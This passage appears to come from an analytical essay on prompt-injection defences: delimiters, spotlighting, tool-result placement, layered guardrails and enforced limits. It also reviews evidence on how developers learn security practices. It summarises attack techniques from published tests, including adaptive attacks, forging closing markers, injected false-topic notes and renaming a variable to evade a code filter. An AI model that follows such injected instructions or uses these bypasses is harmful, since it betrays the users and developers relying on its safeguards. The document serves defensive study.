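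In *Regarding the “untrusted_text blocks” Described in the Model Spec*, a developer described testing a marker from the April 2025 version, a block labelled as untrusted text. The marker seemed to work, but the developer had used GPT-3.5-Turbo. As someone pointed out in a reply, that model is older than the marker, so it could not have learned what the label meant. This result was the same sort of evidence as the course's demonstration. The person who replied had tried GPT-4.1 and found it less likely to obey instructions inside such blocks.

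In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions of different rank. Its average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, with little loss of other abilities. The model still fails sometimes, so treating the ranking as a barrier is risky. Because the training concerns the rank of messages, it supports putting text in the right kind of message more directly than it supports using any particular delimiters.

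### What tests of marking have measured

Ten months after Willison's post, Microsoft researchers published an early measurement in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024). They tested three ways of making untrusted text stand out, which they call spotlighting. They wrote 1,000 synthetic documents containing attacks meant to make the model reply with a single keyword, and ran them on three OpenAI models, including the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.

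About 60% of the attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded with no defence. A written warning alone barely changed that rate, but a warning with delimiters cut it by about half. This is the closest thing to a test of the course's advice on a model from that time, although the course's sample prompt had no such warning. Hines and colleagues still recommend against delimiters, because an attacker who learns the system prompt can forge them and better options are easy to build.

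One of those options, datamarking, replaces every space in the untrusted text with a special character. It cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo to about 3% when the model summarised documents and 8% when it answered questions about them. The other option rewrites the whole text in an encoding such as base64. This cut the rate to between zero and 2%, but GPT-3.5-Turbo often misread the encoded text and so became much worse at its ordinary tasks, while GPT-4 handled the encoded text well.

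Hines and colleagues did not know why spotlighting works. Google's researchers offer a partial answer in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). They inserted a warning marker into emails at every eighth character and found that it helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection. If datamarking works the same way, that would explain why delimiters did worse, since markers at the two ends leave the attack's tokens intact. Part of the benefit would then come from garbling the attack rather than from the model distinguishing the marked text from its instructions.

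These results came from fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), spotlighting limited some fixed attacks to a 1% success rate, but attacks that adapted to it succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Recent tests of delimiters give very different results for different models. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, put markers around everything an agent's tools returned and told the agent not to follow instructions inside them. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, this made Qwen3.8-27B much safer, did almost nothing for Nemotron-3-Nano and made Gemma-4-12B slightly less safe. The researchers ran the benchmark with markers only once per model, so the small change for Gemma may be due to chance. Their own method, which trains the model to behave as though the injected instructions were absent, cut Gemma's attack success rate to 1% but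 did no better than the markers on Qwen. All of the attacks used in these tests were fixed in advance.

In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models that sort news articles by topic. To each article they added a note that named a wrong topic and called it certain. With no defence, three general-purpose models accepted the wrong topic almost every time, so the hope expressed in the second course, that newer models would need less reminding, has not held for this task. A brief warning hardly helped. Markers with explicit rules cut the rate of accepting the wrong topic to 2% on two of the models, and accuracy on ordinary articles changed by at most one percentage point.

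On the third model, gpt-6-luna, the attack's success depended on where the rules were placed. The note succeeded 33% of the time when the rules came after the question, and 3% when the same rules were in a system message. With the rules after the question, a version that forged the closing marker succeeded 89% of the time, against 29% for the plain note on the same articles. The attacker could exploit the markers themselves, as Willison warned in 2023. Moving the rules to the system message reduced the forged version's success rate to 4%.

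| Test | Model | Attack success without marking | With markers and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hines and colleagues, summaries | GPT-3.5-Turbo | about 60% | about 30% |
| Dhouib and colleagues, agent tasks | Gemma-4-12B | 39.5% | 43.9% |
| | Nemotron-3-Nano | 11.7% | 11.4% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Yao and colleagues, news topics | Kimi-K3 | 100% | 2% |
| | Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 2% |
| | gpt-6-luna, rules after the question | 100% | 33% |
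| | gpt-6-luna, rules in the system message | 100% | 3% |

The attacks and tasks differ between tests, so only comparisons within a test are meaningful. Yao and colleagues also did not test the markers and the rules separately, so it is unclear how much the markers contributed.

A drop from 100% to 2% is well worth a few lines of code. It is most valuable against accidents, which Hines and colleagues also describe, where a model acts on an instruction that someone wrote for a human reader, because nobody is repeatedly trying to make the model fail. An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

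Instead of improvised markers, developers can use the message types that models learn to rank. Gros and Gleave (2026) tested this in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, using models that grade other models' answers. They presented the untrusted answer as a tool result, which has the lowest rank, and had a second model refine attacks against each arrangement. Across 60 comparisons on seven models, the tool format was clearly more vulnerable in 29 and clearly safer in one. Gros and Gleave suggest that models may trust tool results because tools often provide correct information during training.

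A warning in the system message sometimes worked much better. On a maths-grading task, it cut the success rate of attacks against GPT-5.4 from 43% to 2%, but against Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 57% to 52%.

Anthropic advises developers to deliver outside text only as a tool result. In these tests, moving the answer from the user's message into a tool result raised the attack's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the maths task from 66% to 91%. Adding warnings to the tool format lowered it to 28%. The tool calls were imitations and the models were grading answers, so the advice may still be right for agents that use real tools. Developers of grading systems should test both placements before following it.

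## Three views of what this teaching does

Markers with rules stopped nearly every attack in some of these tests and made almost no difference in others. People who accept these results can still disagree about whether teaching such measures helps. Some writers think imperfect measures are worth teaching because several together reduce harm. Critics think the teaching makes developers overconfident. A third group thinks the wording of the advice matters less than whether the software enforces a limit and makes that clear to the developer. Many writers hold parts of more than one view, and many work for companies that sell security products.

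### Practical guidance

Model companies, security vendors and many tutorial writers recommend layered guardrails. So does the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP (2026) presents the latest edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a ranking of risks, as a practical guide for developers. According to Cyber Security News, each entry includes layered mitigations.

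The argument for layers goes roughly like this:

1. No available measure stops every attack. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, whom ReversingLabs quotes, says "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero".
2. Most measures stop some attacks.
3. Different measures miss different attacks. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* describes layered controls that "compensate for one another's shortfalls", and Addy Osmani compares them to the seat belts, airbags and brakes in a car.
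4. An attack is therefore less likely to get past several measures than past one.
5. Developers are already building, so several imperfect measures now are better than a perfect one that may never arrive.

In its guide to building agents, OpenAI similarly advises developers to start with guardrails for known risks, add more as they find new weaknesses, and use ordinary access controls as well.

Writers build their guides around short examples but rarely argue that these are the best way to teach. Their claim that guidance can change quickly has better support. OpenAI and DeepLearning.AI were teaching a more careful version of the delimiter advice by June 2023, before Microsoft's researchers published their measurements in spring 2024.

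OWASP's new edition also contains some evidence from outside the laboratory. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP compared a practitioner vote with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to prevent prompt injection that few successful attacks reach the databases.

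If OWASP is right, partial measures are already preventing a lot of harm. But incident counts can't show this without a rough estimate of how many attacks people attempted. The databases may also miss many cases, since tricking a chatbot into giving a refund doesn't clearly belong in a list of software flaws.

#### Layers that fail together

The argument depends heavily on the third step. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1³, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. But if half of each layer's misses are attacks that all three miss, about 5% get through, fifty times as many.

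Guardrails that rely on language models do share a weakness. As David C wrote for the NCSC, detecting injections, training models to put instructions above data and marking the data all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model doesn't inherently make. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) found that a stack of such layers still leaked, though much less severely than single layers, while a fixed output filter did not. The researchers' company sells tools for verifying defences.

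Layers can also overlap in ordinary code. OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* includes a sample program with four of them:

1. The program rejects messages that contain suspicious words or patterns.
2. It sends a message to a human reviewer if the message contains enough high-risk terms.
3. It cleans the remaining text and puts it in a structured prompt.
4. It checks the model's reply for signs of a leak.

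Five of the nine terms that count towards human review also trigger the first filter when they appear as separate words, so messages that use them this way never reach the reviewer. None of the nine terms concerns money, so a request for a large refund wouldn't reach the reviewer either.

Another fault in the first filter is that its check for misspelled words also matches the correct spellings, including "delete" and "system". A customer who asked the shop to delete an old address would get a refusal. OWASP's test for the program wouldn't reveal this because it contains only attacks and reports the share blocked. OWASP does warn in the same document that persistent attackers can eventually get past most current defences.

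*The Economist* has defended redundancy by pointing to Victorian engineers, who overbuilt their bridges because they couldn't trust their iron. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, mostly agrees with the comparison but rejects it for security, where "99% is a failing grade". An attacker will keep looking for the 1% that gets through, a danger that bad iron doesn't pose to a bridge.

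A stack of safeguards is more convincing when its layers work in different ways. Red Hat's *Every layer counts* (2026) describes six layers, including guardrails on the conversation, a sandboxed process and an isolated runtime. Each is designed on the assumption that the one above it has failed, so an attacker who fools the model still has to break out of the sandbox.

#### Old advice and commercial interests

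Revising the list quickly only helps readers who find the new version. CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* still explains version 1.1, on a page that advertises the company's 2026 threat report. Version 1.1, which OWASP (2023) keeps on its own site, lists insecure output handling second. The 2026 edition ranks it tenth, and ranks third excessive agency, where a model has more power than its task needs. Accounts of the new edition don't always agree. Invicti puts unbounded consumption, which includes attacks that run up a developer's bill, in sixth place, while Cyber Security News puts it tenth.

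Companies with products to sell help write and fund OWASP's guidance. In a September announcement, OWASP (2026) named four new sponsors, including the security companies F5 and WitnessAI. The list's founder, Steve Wilson, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, another security company. Prompt Security's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Apps* says the company's chief executive played a significant role in compiling the list. Red Hat sells all six of its layers as one platform. These companies probably know the attacks well, but few have a commercial reason to tell a developer that a layer is unnecessary.

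### False assurance

Critics argue that tutorials can make developers too confident in a safety measure. Willison noted that prompting is new, unpredictable and poorly documented, which makes it "easy to assume" that a proposed fix is effective. A reader who sees one example work, but isn't given a failure rate, can't tell whether the measure stops 98% of attacks or half of them. Developers who think the problem is solved may then give the system more access, such as a higher refund limit or a connection to customer records.

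This can leave the system more dangerous than before, even if the guardrail works. The expected loss from an attempted attack is the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the damage if it does. Suppose the shop has no guardrail and caps refunds at £20, and half of all attacks succeed. The expected loss is £10 per attempt. The shop then adds a guardrail that cuts the success rate to 10%, and the owner feels safe enough to raise the cap to £500. The expected loss is now £50. A cap of £100 would have kept it at £10. Economists call taking more risk in response to a safety measure "risk compensation".

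In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff describes how a large company might come to trust a guardrail too much. A vendor attacks the company's models with automated tools, which always find something, and then offers a guardrail that it says catches almost everything. The vendor's figures come from a fixed set of attacks designed for other models, so the guardrail looks better than it is. Schulhoff concludes that guardrails don't protect their buyers and "likely make you overconfident in your security posture".

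Overconfidence could also build up across an organisation. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea that organisations which get away with ignoring safety rules come to treat this as normal. Some people partly blame this process for the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. On Rehberger's account, a year without serious damage from prompt injection could make a company more relaxed about the risk without making its agents any safer. OWASP's defense effect would attribute the same year to good protection. Schulhoff offers a third explanation, that agents were not yet capable or common enough to cause serious damage.

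#### Missing evidence about readers

None of these writers measured whether readers became more confident or granted more access. Schulhoff calls the sales story "somewhat speculative" and relies mostly on evidence that guardrails fail and on conversations with people in the industry. Schulhoff reports that guardrails did not discourage attackers in live contests, but those attackers had come to break guardrails, and someone trying to cheat a kettle shop might give up sooner.

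Some evidence suggests that publishers expect guardrails to lead to wider use. OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) opens with promising pilot projects that stall because nobody can say whether they are safe to deploy, and presents itself as a way to get them into production. But it is reasonable to give a system more access after making it safer, so the critics need to show that developers grant more access than the improvement justifies. Researchers could test this by giving similar groups of developers the same tutorial with and without failure rates, then comparing the permissions they set.

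The criticism also fits some tutorials better than others. Agentic Software Engineering describes a filter meant to stop GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, from reproducing public code, and shows that changing a variable name to French was enough to get around it. A reader of that page is unlikely to conclude that filters have solved the problem.

Critics also have products and services to sell. Schulhoff offers courses on attacking AI systems and private testing for companies. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security for AI applications, warns in *Beyond the Guardrail Trap* (2025) that guardrails alone create "a false sense of security". One of the company's vice-presidents also praises OWASP's list in the September announcement.

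Critics have the same problem with old pages. Schulhoff praised XML tags in 2024, but in the later post calls prompt-based defences, which would normally include tags, "the worst of the worst" and says a competition in early 2023 had already shown that they didn't work. The post now carries a note, from February 2026, that its account of a defence called CaMeL is wrong, but the mistaken account is still there below the note.

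### Enforcement

A careful warning about delimiters may change what a developer expects, but it doesn't limit what the model can do. People who hold the enforcement view therefore care more about the software than about the tutorial.

Yan (2026) argues in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* that security rules in CLAUDE.md, the instruction file for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, give developers no feedback. In ordinary software, developers learn of a mistake when code fails to compile or a test fails. Some rules in CLAUDE.md match a built-in control, such as a setting that blocks a command, while others depend entirely on how the model interprets them. Both look the same in the file, which Yan calls a "write-only channel". A better-written tutorial wouldn't fix this, because developers still wouldn't know which of their rules are enforced. Yan wants platforms to show beside each rule whether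 it is enforced or only advisory, and to log when a rule would have applied.

Zenity Labs' *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI* contrasts hard boundaries, which software enforces, with soft ones, which depend on a model's training or instructions. Some input will always defeat a soft boundary, but an attacker needs a software bug to get past a hard one. In one of Zenity's examples, Salesforce's assistant looked up customer records and displayed them without passing them back to the model, so instructions in a record couldn't reach it. Zenity says only strict control over where data flows has stopped its testers from building attacks that need no action by the victim. Zenity sells security for agents, and its claim covers only the systems its testers tried.

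Supporters of layered guidance have adopted much of this view. Invicti quotes OWASP's advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. OWASP has also taken on an Agent Control Standard, meant to help developers enforce limits while an agent runs. Willison recommends removing an agent's ability to send stolen data out. David C goes further, saying in a remark quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

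#### Rules that software cannot check

Many rules that developers want are hard to turn into a fixed check. To enforce "never log personal data", software would have to recognise personal data in any form. A pattern can find most card numbers, but not a customer's remark about an illness. Yan found that only about 4% to 16% of the security rules in a sample of public CLAUDE.md files had a matching built-in control, depending on how strictly a match was defined.

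Labelling the remaining rules as advisory would be more honest, but it wouldn't protect the customer. The developer could instead enforce a broader limit, such as blocking the agent from all customer records. But Yan doesn't count a control as a match if it also blocks many safe actions, and a shop's support bot is of little use if it can't see orders. Zenity concedes that hard boundaries "nerf the agent", and says vendors have removed several of them under pressure to win users.

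The evidence for the enforcement view is also incomplete. Yan studied files rather than developers, so it is unclear how many developers wrongly believe that something enforces their rules.

### Four questions of fact

The views lead to different predictions about four things researchers can measure. These predictions follow from the supporters' arguments, though supporters seldom state them this precisely.

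| Question | Practical guidance | False assurance | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance: do developers take safety advice from this material? | Yes, and they update their software when the advice changes | Yes, and they then grant more access than the measures justify | Defaults and feedback from the software affect practice more than advice does |
| Copying: does sample code end up in working software? | Yes, and developers adapt it and add layers | Yes, mostly unchanged and without the caveats | Copied limits protect the software, while copied wording does so unreliably |
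| Effectiveness: do the claimed success rates hold up? | Single measures help somewhat, and stacks help clearly more | Rates look good in demonstrations and fall sharply when attackers adapt | Measures that rely on a model eventually fail, while fixed limits hold unless they have a bug |
| Testing: how often do teams test what they adopt? | Often enough to find weak layers and replace them | Rarely, because the demonstration already seemed to work | Rarely for written rules, more often where the software reports a failure |

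Evidence that developers copy a lot of sample code would fit both the practical guidance view and the false assurance view. To tell those two apart, researchers would need to know whether the same developers tested the code and whether they later gave the system more access. If developers rarely use tutorials for safety advice, the teaching can't do much good or harm. High detection rates alone wouldn't refute the critics, since the shop's guardrail stopped most attacks and the owner still expected to lose more money.

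## Whether developers rely on tutorials for safety advice

Surveys show that most developers still search online for answers to technical questions of all kinds, and that most also ask an AI assistant. None of the surveys, interviews and experiments described below measured how developers learn about guardrails in particular, so the evidence on safety advice is indirect.

### Where developers look for answers

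Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries for its annual Developer Survey in mid-2026. Respondents were asked where they look for answers and could choose several options. Of the 16,664 who answered that question, 83% chose "search online" and 70% chose "ask an AI agent", according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

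A search can lead to a vendor's documentation, a blog tutorial or an AI-written summary at the top of the results, so the 83% doesn't show how many people read tutorials. For specific answers, respondents most often went to colleagues (72%), followed by the code itself (63%) and documentation (60%). A developer who asks a colleague about prompt injection may still get advice that the colleague learned from a tutorial.

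These respondents are not a random sample. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so people who use the site often are more likely to take part. They may also be more inclined than other developers to look things up. Stack Overflow has a commercial interest in the results because it sells its archive of answers to companies that build AI systems.

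In February 2026 Stack Overflow ran a smaller survey on learning that it designed with OpenAI (*Domain expertise still wanted*, 2026). Almost 900 people responded, and 64% said they used AI to learn. Stack Overflow compares this with 44% in 2025 and 37% in 2024. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the earlier percentages covered only people who were learning to code, according to Stack Overflow's *Are you learning with AI?* (2026).

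In the February survey, 36% of early-career developers and 39% of mid-career developers said they turned to AI first. Among experienced developers, 30% started with technical documentation and 29% with AI. Stack Overflow suggests that lack of time may explain why fewer developers now start with documentation.

Only 1% of respondents used AI alone, while 58% used both AI and technical documentation. Stack Overflow interprets this overlap as a sign that people check AI answers. But its charts cover resources used over the last three years, so someone who read a manual in 2024 and asked a chatbot in 2026 would count as using both. The overlap shows that respondents still read documentation, but not that they use it to check particular AI answers.

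### Asking an assistant that has read the tutorial

Coding assistants are trained on public text, including tutorials, and many can also open web pages while they work. If a developer asks one to protect a chatbot against prompt injection, it may suggest putting triple quotes around the customer's message. That suggestion could come from the 2023 course, one of the many later tutorials based on it, or a vendor's current guide, and the developer usually can't tell which. In a survey, this developer would truthfully report asking an AI agent and reading no tutorials. Surveys could therefore show that developers use tutorials less, even if the advice in tutorials spreads as widely as before.

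The change could help or harm the developer. An assistant that has read both the original advice and the later objections might add the missing warning or limit the refund tool without being asked. It might also repeat the advice without the caveat. Assistants may also miss corrections. If OpenAI fixes a reversed condition on its website, anyone who reads the page gets the new version immediately, but an assistant that relies on its training may keep producing the old one.

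In the 2026 survey, 93% of 13,945 respondents said source citations were at least somewhat important for trusting an AI assistant's answer, and 52% said they were very important. Some respondents (16%) said they now visit Stack Overflow more often to check the source of an AI answer. But a citation helps less when the source has no evidence either. If an assistant cites a tutorial that recommends delimiters without having tested them, the developer can see where the advice came from but not whether it works.

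Stack Overflow also asked how much people trust the output of AI tools in their work. Of 14,304 respondents, 48% chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", and only 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Trusting output that is easy to verify is sensible for most code, because a broken page or a wrong total is easy to notice, but it offers less protection with guardrails, where code that runs without errors can still miss most attacks.

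### How practitioners judge what they find

The closest evidence on how people learn AI safety at work comes from interviews about responsible AI, which broadly means efforts to prevent harms such as unfair decisions, loss of privacy and dangerous outputs. For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (2024), Madaio, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 16 people who build AI products and 24 who create training for them, from 16 organisations in total.

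Most participants had learned about responsible AI on the job. Some employers required training, but many had to find material themselves, a process the researchers call foraging. They searched company archives and the web, took online courses, and read books and research papers. They also learned from colleagues in team chats and reading groups, and some began teaching others while still learning.

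Many worried about the quality of what they found. One product manager wanted "an authorized dealer of information" whose material was based on research, but relied mostly on people with large Twitter followings. Others pointed out that newcomers may not know what to search for. The same problem could easily affect guardrails, since a developer who has never heard the term "prompt injection" is unlikely to search for a defence against it.

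Learners and teachers often wanted different things. According to one educator, people who had to pass a company review asked for instructions they could follow. Other educators feared that this would turn the subject into a box-ticking exercise, but their employers wanted short courses that many people could take. One described a requirement that anyone be able to finish an exercise in 45 minutes to an hour. The educators also found it easier to assess whether someone had calculated a metric correctly than whether they could foresee a harm, so some relied on participants' testimonials. A short guardrail lesson with code to paste gives these learners what they asked for, but it also has the drawback of turning the subject into box-ticking.

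The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Madaio and colleagues recruited partly through their professional contacts and required some experience with responsible AI, so they probably missed developers who never look for advice. Much of the training was about fairness, although some educators taught adversarial testing of generative models, which is closer to testing a guardrail. Companies have had plenty of encouragement to teach responsible AI. A review from August 2026, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, cites 15 works on the importance of internal training.

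#### Belief and experience at Microsoft

Developers who worry about quality don't necessarily look for research. In *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering*, Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird (2016) surveyed developers, testers and managers at Microsoft about 16 claims, such as whether code reviews improve quality. They invited about 2,500 people, and 564 responded. Each respondent then ranked the influences behind their two strongest opinions.

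| Influence on opinion | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Personal experience | 1,033 |
| Peers | 674 |
| Mentors or managers | 499 |
| Research papers | 257 |
| Other | 148 |

In the survey, articles in industry magazines ranked between managers and research papers. Documentation and tutorials were not among the options, so the results don't measure how much they matter.

Some of the respondents' beliefs matched the research. They agreed most strongly that code reviews improve quality, which many studies support. They were almost as sure that coding standards do, but Devanbu and colleagues could find only one published study on this, and it had found little benefit. Respondents most doubted the claim that fixing a defect is riskier than adding a feature, although the evidence for it was fairly strong.

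Devanbu and colleagues also compared two large Microsoft projects whose members disagreed about whether teams spread over several locations produce code as good as teams in one place. Both groups had years of relevant experience, but people who worked on an operating system tended to say no, and people who worked on a web service tended to say yes. Records from both projects showed that location had very little effect on quality.

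Experience is probably an even worse guide to guardrails, since developers may never notice a missed attack. Tutorials also give developers some experience, because running the sample and seeing it block an attack may persuade them more than a failure rate in a research paper. This is only a plausible extension of the Microsoft survey's results, since nobody in the survey was judging such a demonstration.

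### The Android experiment

*You Get Where You're Looking for* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2016) gave programmers different information sources and examined the code they wrote. Unlike surveys and interviews, this experiment did not depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. It concerned ordinary software security on Android phones, years before coding assistants became common. It is still useful because it separates the effect of a source from the effect of the kind of developer who chooses it.

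The researchers recruited 54 people with some experience of Android programming, 89% of them students. They assigned each person to one of four groups:

- the official Android documentation only
- Stack Overflow only
- two books only
- free choice of any website, with the books also available

Everyone worked on the same partly finished app and had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks. They had to set up an encrypted connection despite a faulty certificate, store a user's login details, let the developer's other apps use one of the app's services, and make a button dial a support number. Each task had at least one secure and one insecure solution. For example, the secure way to dial the support number needed no special permission, while the insecure way gave the app permission to make calls. The researchers had checked that every source contained a secure answer. They did not mention security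 in their instructions, because developers at work are usually trying to get a feature running.

In a magazine article the next year, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) reported that people with Stack Overflow completed 67% of their tasks and people with books 66%, against 40% for those with the official documentation. Among the solutions that worked, the order was different:

| Source | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure | Share secure |
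|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 | 85.7% |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 | 73.0% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 | 65.5% |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 | 51.4% |

The Stack Overflow group's solutions were significantly less secure than those of the documentation and book groups, but its difference from the free-choice group could be due to chance. The documentation and Stack Overflow groups were about the same size, and each produced 18 secure solutions. The Stack Overflow group also produced 14 more insecure solutions than the documentation group, whose members more often produced nothing that worked. Several people with documentation or books could explain the secure approach but couldn't turn it into code.

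A manager who only needs the feature to work would prefer the Stack Overflow group's results, but an unfinished feature is often safer for customers than an insecure one. The percentages also exclude abandoned tasks, so giving up on a difficult security problem would not lower a group's percentage.

#### Reading one source and copying another

The free-choice group best shows what people do when nobody restricts their sources. All of them opened the official documentation, and for most it made up between half and 85% of the pages they visited, not counting Google searches. All but one also used Stack Overflow. As time ran out, they often pasted code from it, and their results were closer to the Stack Overflow group's than to the documentation group's. If a survey had asked these people which source they used most, they would have answered "official documentation", even though much of their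 code came from elsewhere.

Many of the answers they found were poor. The Stack Overflow and free-choice groups visited 41 relevant discussions, 20 of which contained code they could paste. Ten of those 20 offered only insecure code, and only three of the ten discussed the danger. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, later studied how pasting code from Stack Overflow affects the security of Android apps.

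Participants were more likely to consider the books and official documentation correct than Stack Overflow, and some recognised the risk in what they pasted. One said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the code anyway. Overconfidence does not easily explain this choice, and a clearer warning would not have told this person anything new. A secure example that was just as easy to paste might have helped more, and Acar and colleagues recommend adding such examples to official documentation.

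Participants were supposed to think aloud, but most never mentioned security, and it didn't come up in 79% of the tasks. The 14 who worked or had recently worked as programmers completed slightly more tasks than the others, but their solutions were no more secure.

The same researchers had surveyed 295 Android developers in 2015, after emailing 50,000 addresses. Most of those who had looked up certificates or encryption said they did so much as they would for any other programming problem. Permissions were an exception, with 41% of the developers who had looked them up using the official documentation, 30% using search engines and 29% using Stack Overflow. Acar and colleagues suggest that this is because permissions are specific to Android. Developers may similarly go to OpenAI's own pages for a guardrail in its kit, and to a wider range of sources for general advice on prompt injection.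 But fewer than 1% of the invited developers responded, so even the figures for Android are rough.

The experiment's main result, that official documentation leads to safer code, may not carry over to guardrails. The Android tasks had known secure answers, and the documentation contained them. No documentation has a complete answer to prompt injection, and official pages can contain plain mistakes, as OpenAI's homework check does. The other result, that people under time pressure use whatever works quickly, seems more likely to apply to guardrails.

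### Prominence and quality

Developers who can't judge a safety measure directly may choose one by the reputation of its source. Willison worried about this in 2023, when OpenAI recommended delimiters. Some related evidence comes from safety researchers, who choose among published benchmarks much as developers choose among guides. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, examined all 31 benchmarks they could find on prompt injection, jailbreaks and hallucination (confident false statements by a model) published between November 2022 and November 2024.

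The study measured adoption mainly by how many citations a paper received per day, excluding those by its own authors, and prominence by the *h*-index of the best-known author. The *h*-index is the largest number *h* such that an author has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Adoption and prominence had a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 means that both measures put the benchmarks in the same order and 0 means no consistent relationship. Code quality, scored by automatic tools that look for errors and needless complexity, had no significant correlation with adoption, and prominent authors did not write significantly better code.

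Citations did differ by whether a benchmark's code ran. Two researchers independently tried to run each benchmark's code, with a limit of four hours. Only 39% ran without changes. These benchmarks had significantly more citations per day than those with no available code, while benchmarks that needed repairs did not. In both this study and the Android experiment, people favoured material that worked immediately.

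Chu and colleagues stress that their findings are correlational. Prominent researchers may attract attention because of their names, or because they have better ideas. Tidy code is also a poor measure of a benchmark's quality, since a carefully written benchmark can still test the wrong attacks, and a citation doesn't prove that anyone ran the benchmark. Benchmarks with authors from industry received no more citations than others, which gives little support to the idea that a company's name is enough to attract attention. The results do suggest that even AI safety specialists don't reliably reward quality that is hard to see at a glance, and a developer choosing a guardrail tutorial in a hurry is unlikely to do better.

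### An experiment on guardrails

Researchers could adapt the Android experiment to find out how developers learn guardrails. A 2025 study of responsible AI, *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, has already compared story-based teaching with a baseline version. People who received the stories seemed to learn more, but the sample was too small for statistical claims. An experiment on guardrails would need more people and would have to measure what they build:

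1. Recruit developers who have already built something on a language model. Give each of them the kettle shop's chatbot, with a working refund tool, and ask them to let it read couriers' reports. Say nothing about security.
2. Randomly assign each developer to one of five sources: a model company's documentation without its guardrail pages, the complete documentation, independent tutorials, a coding assistant, or a free choice.
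3. Record the pages they open, the questions they ask the assistant and the code they paste.
4. Have each developer set the bot's refund limit and estimate how many of 100 hostile reports would trigger a refund.
5. Test every finished bot with fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and harmless messages.

The group without guardrail pages matters because the Android experiment had no equivalent. If that group's bots were as safe as the others, the teaching would have made no difference. The free-choice group would show whether developers look for safety advice without being asked, and the recordings would show which source their code came from.

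Comparing each developer's estimate and refund limit with the measured results would directly test for false assurance. To test the enforcement view, the researchers could give half of each group a refund tool that requires approval by default to see whether this changes the results more than the source does.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose half the bots in one group resist every fixed attack, against 70% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many developers in each group:

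*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.5 and *p*₂ = 0.7, *n* is about 90 developers per group, or 450 across five groups. Acar and colleagues had 13 or 14 people in each group, though each person attempted four tasks. Testing the approval setting as well, or comparing many pairs of groups, would require more developers.

In the coding-assistant group, the assistant might write nearly all the code, so researchers would also need to check what it produces alone. They could run the same assistant on the task many times without a developer. If those bots were as safe as the ones built with developers, the developers' own reading would have contributed little, and the next step would be to study which tutorials the assistant had learned from.

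## Whether sample code ends up in working software

Developers copy sample code into their own projects, including its flaws, and some of it reaches apps and services that people use. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary security mistakes rather than guardrails, because researchers can search other people's code for a distinctive mistake. Correct code is harder to trace, since many developers would write the same lines on their own, so researchers have learned more about how bad samples spread than about how good ones do.

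People who write about copied code use four kinds of evidence, which support quite different conclusions.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | A project contains code like the sample | Whether anyone copied it, and whether the project is in use |
| Fork | Someone made their own copy of a whole repository | Whether they ever ran or changed it |
| Download | A person or an automated system fetched a package | How many users there were, and what they did with it |
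| Production deployment | The code runs in a product or service that people use | How many other products contain it |

Evidence of deployment is the rarest. It is also the most useful, because a flaw in an abandoned student project rarely harms anyone.

### Older evidence from PHP and Android

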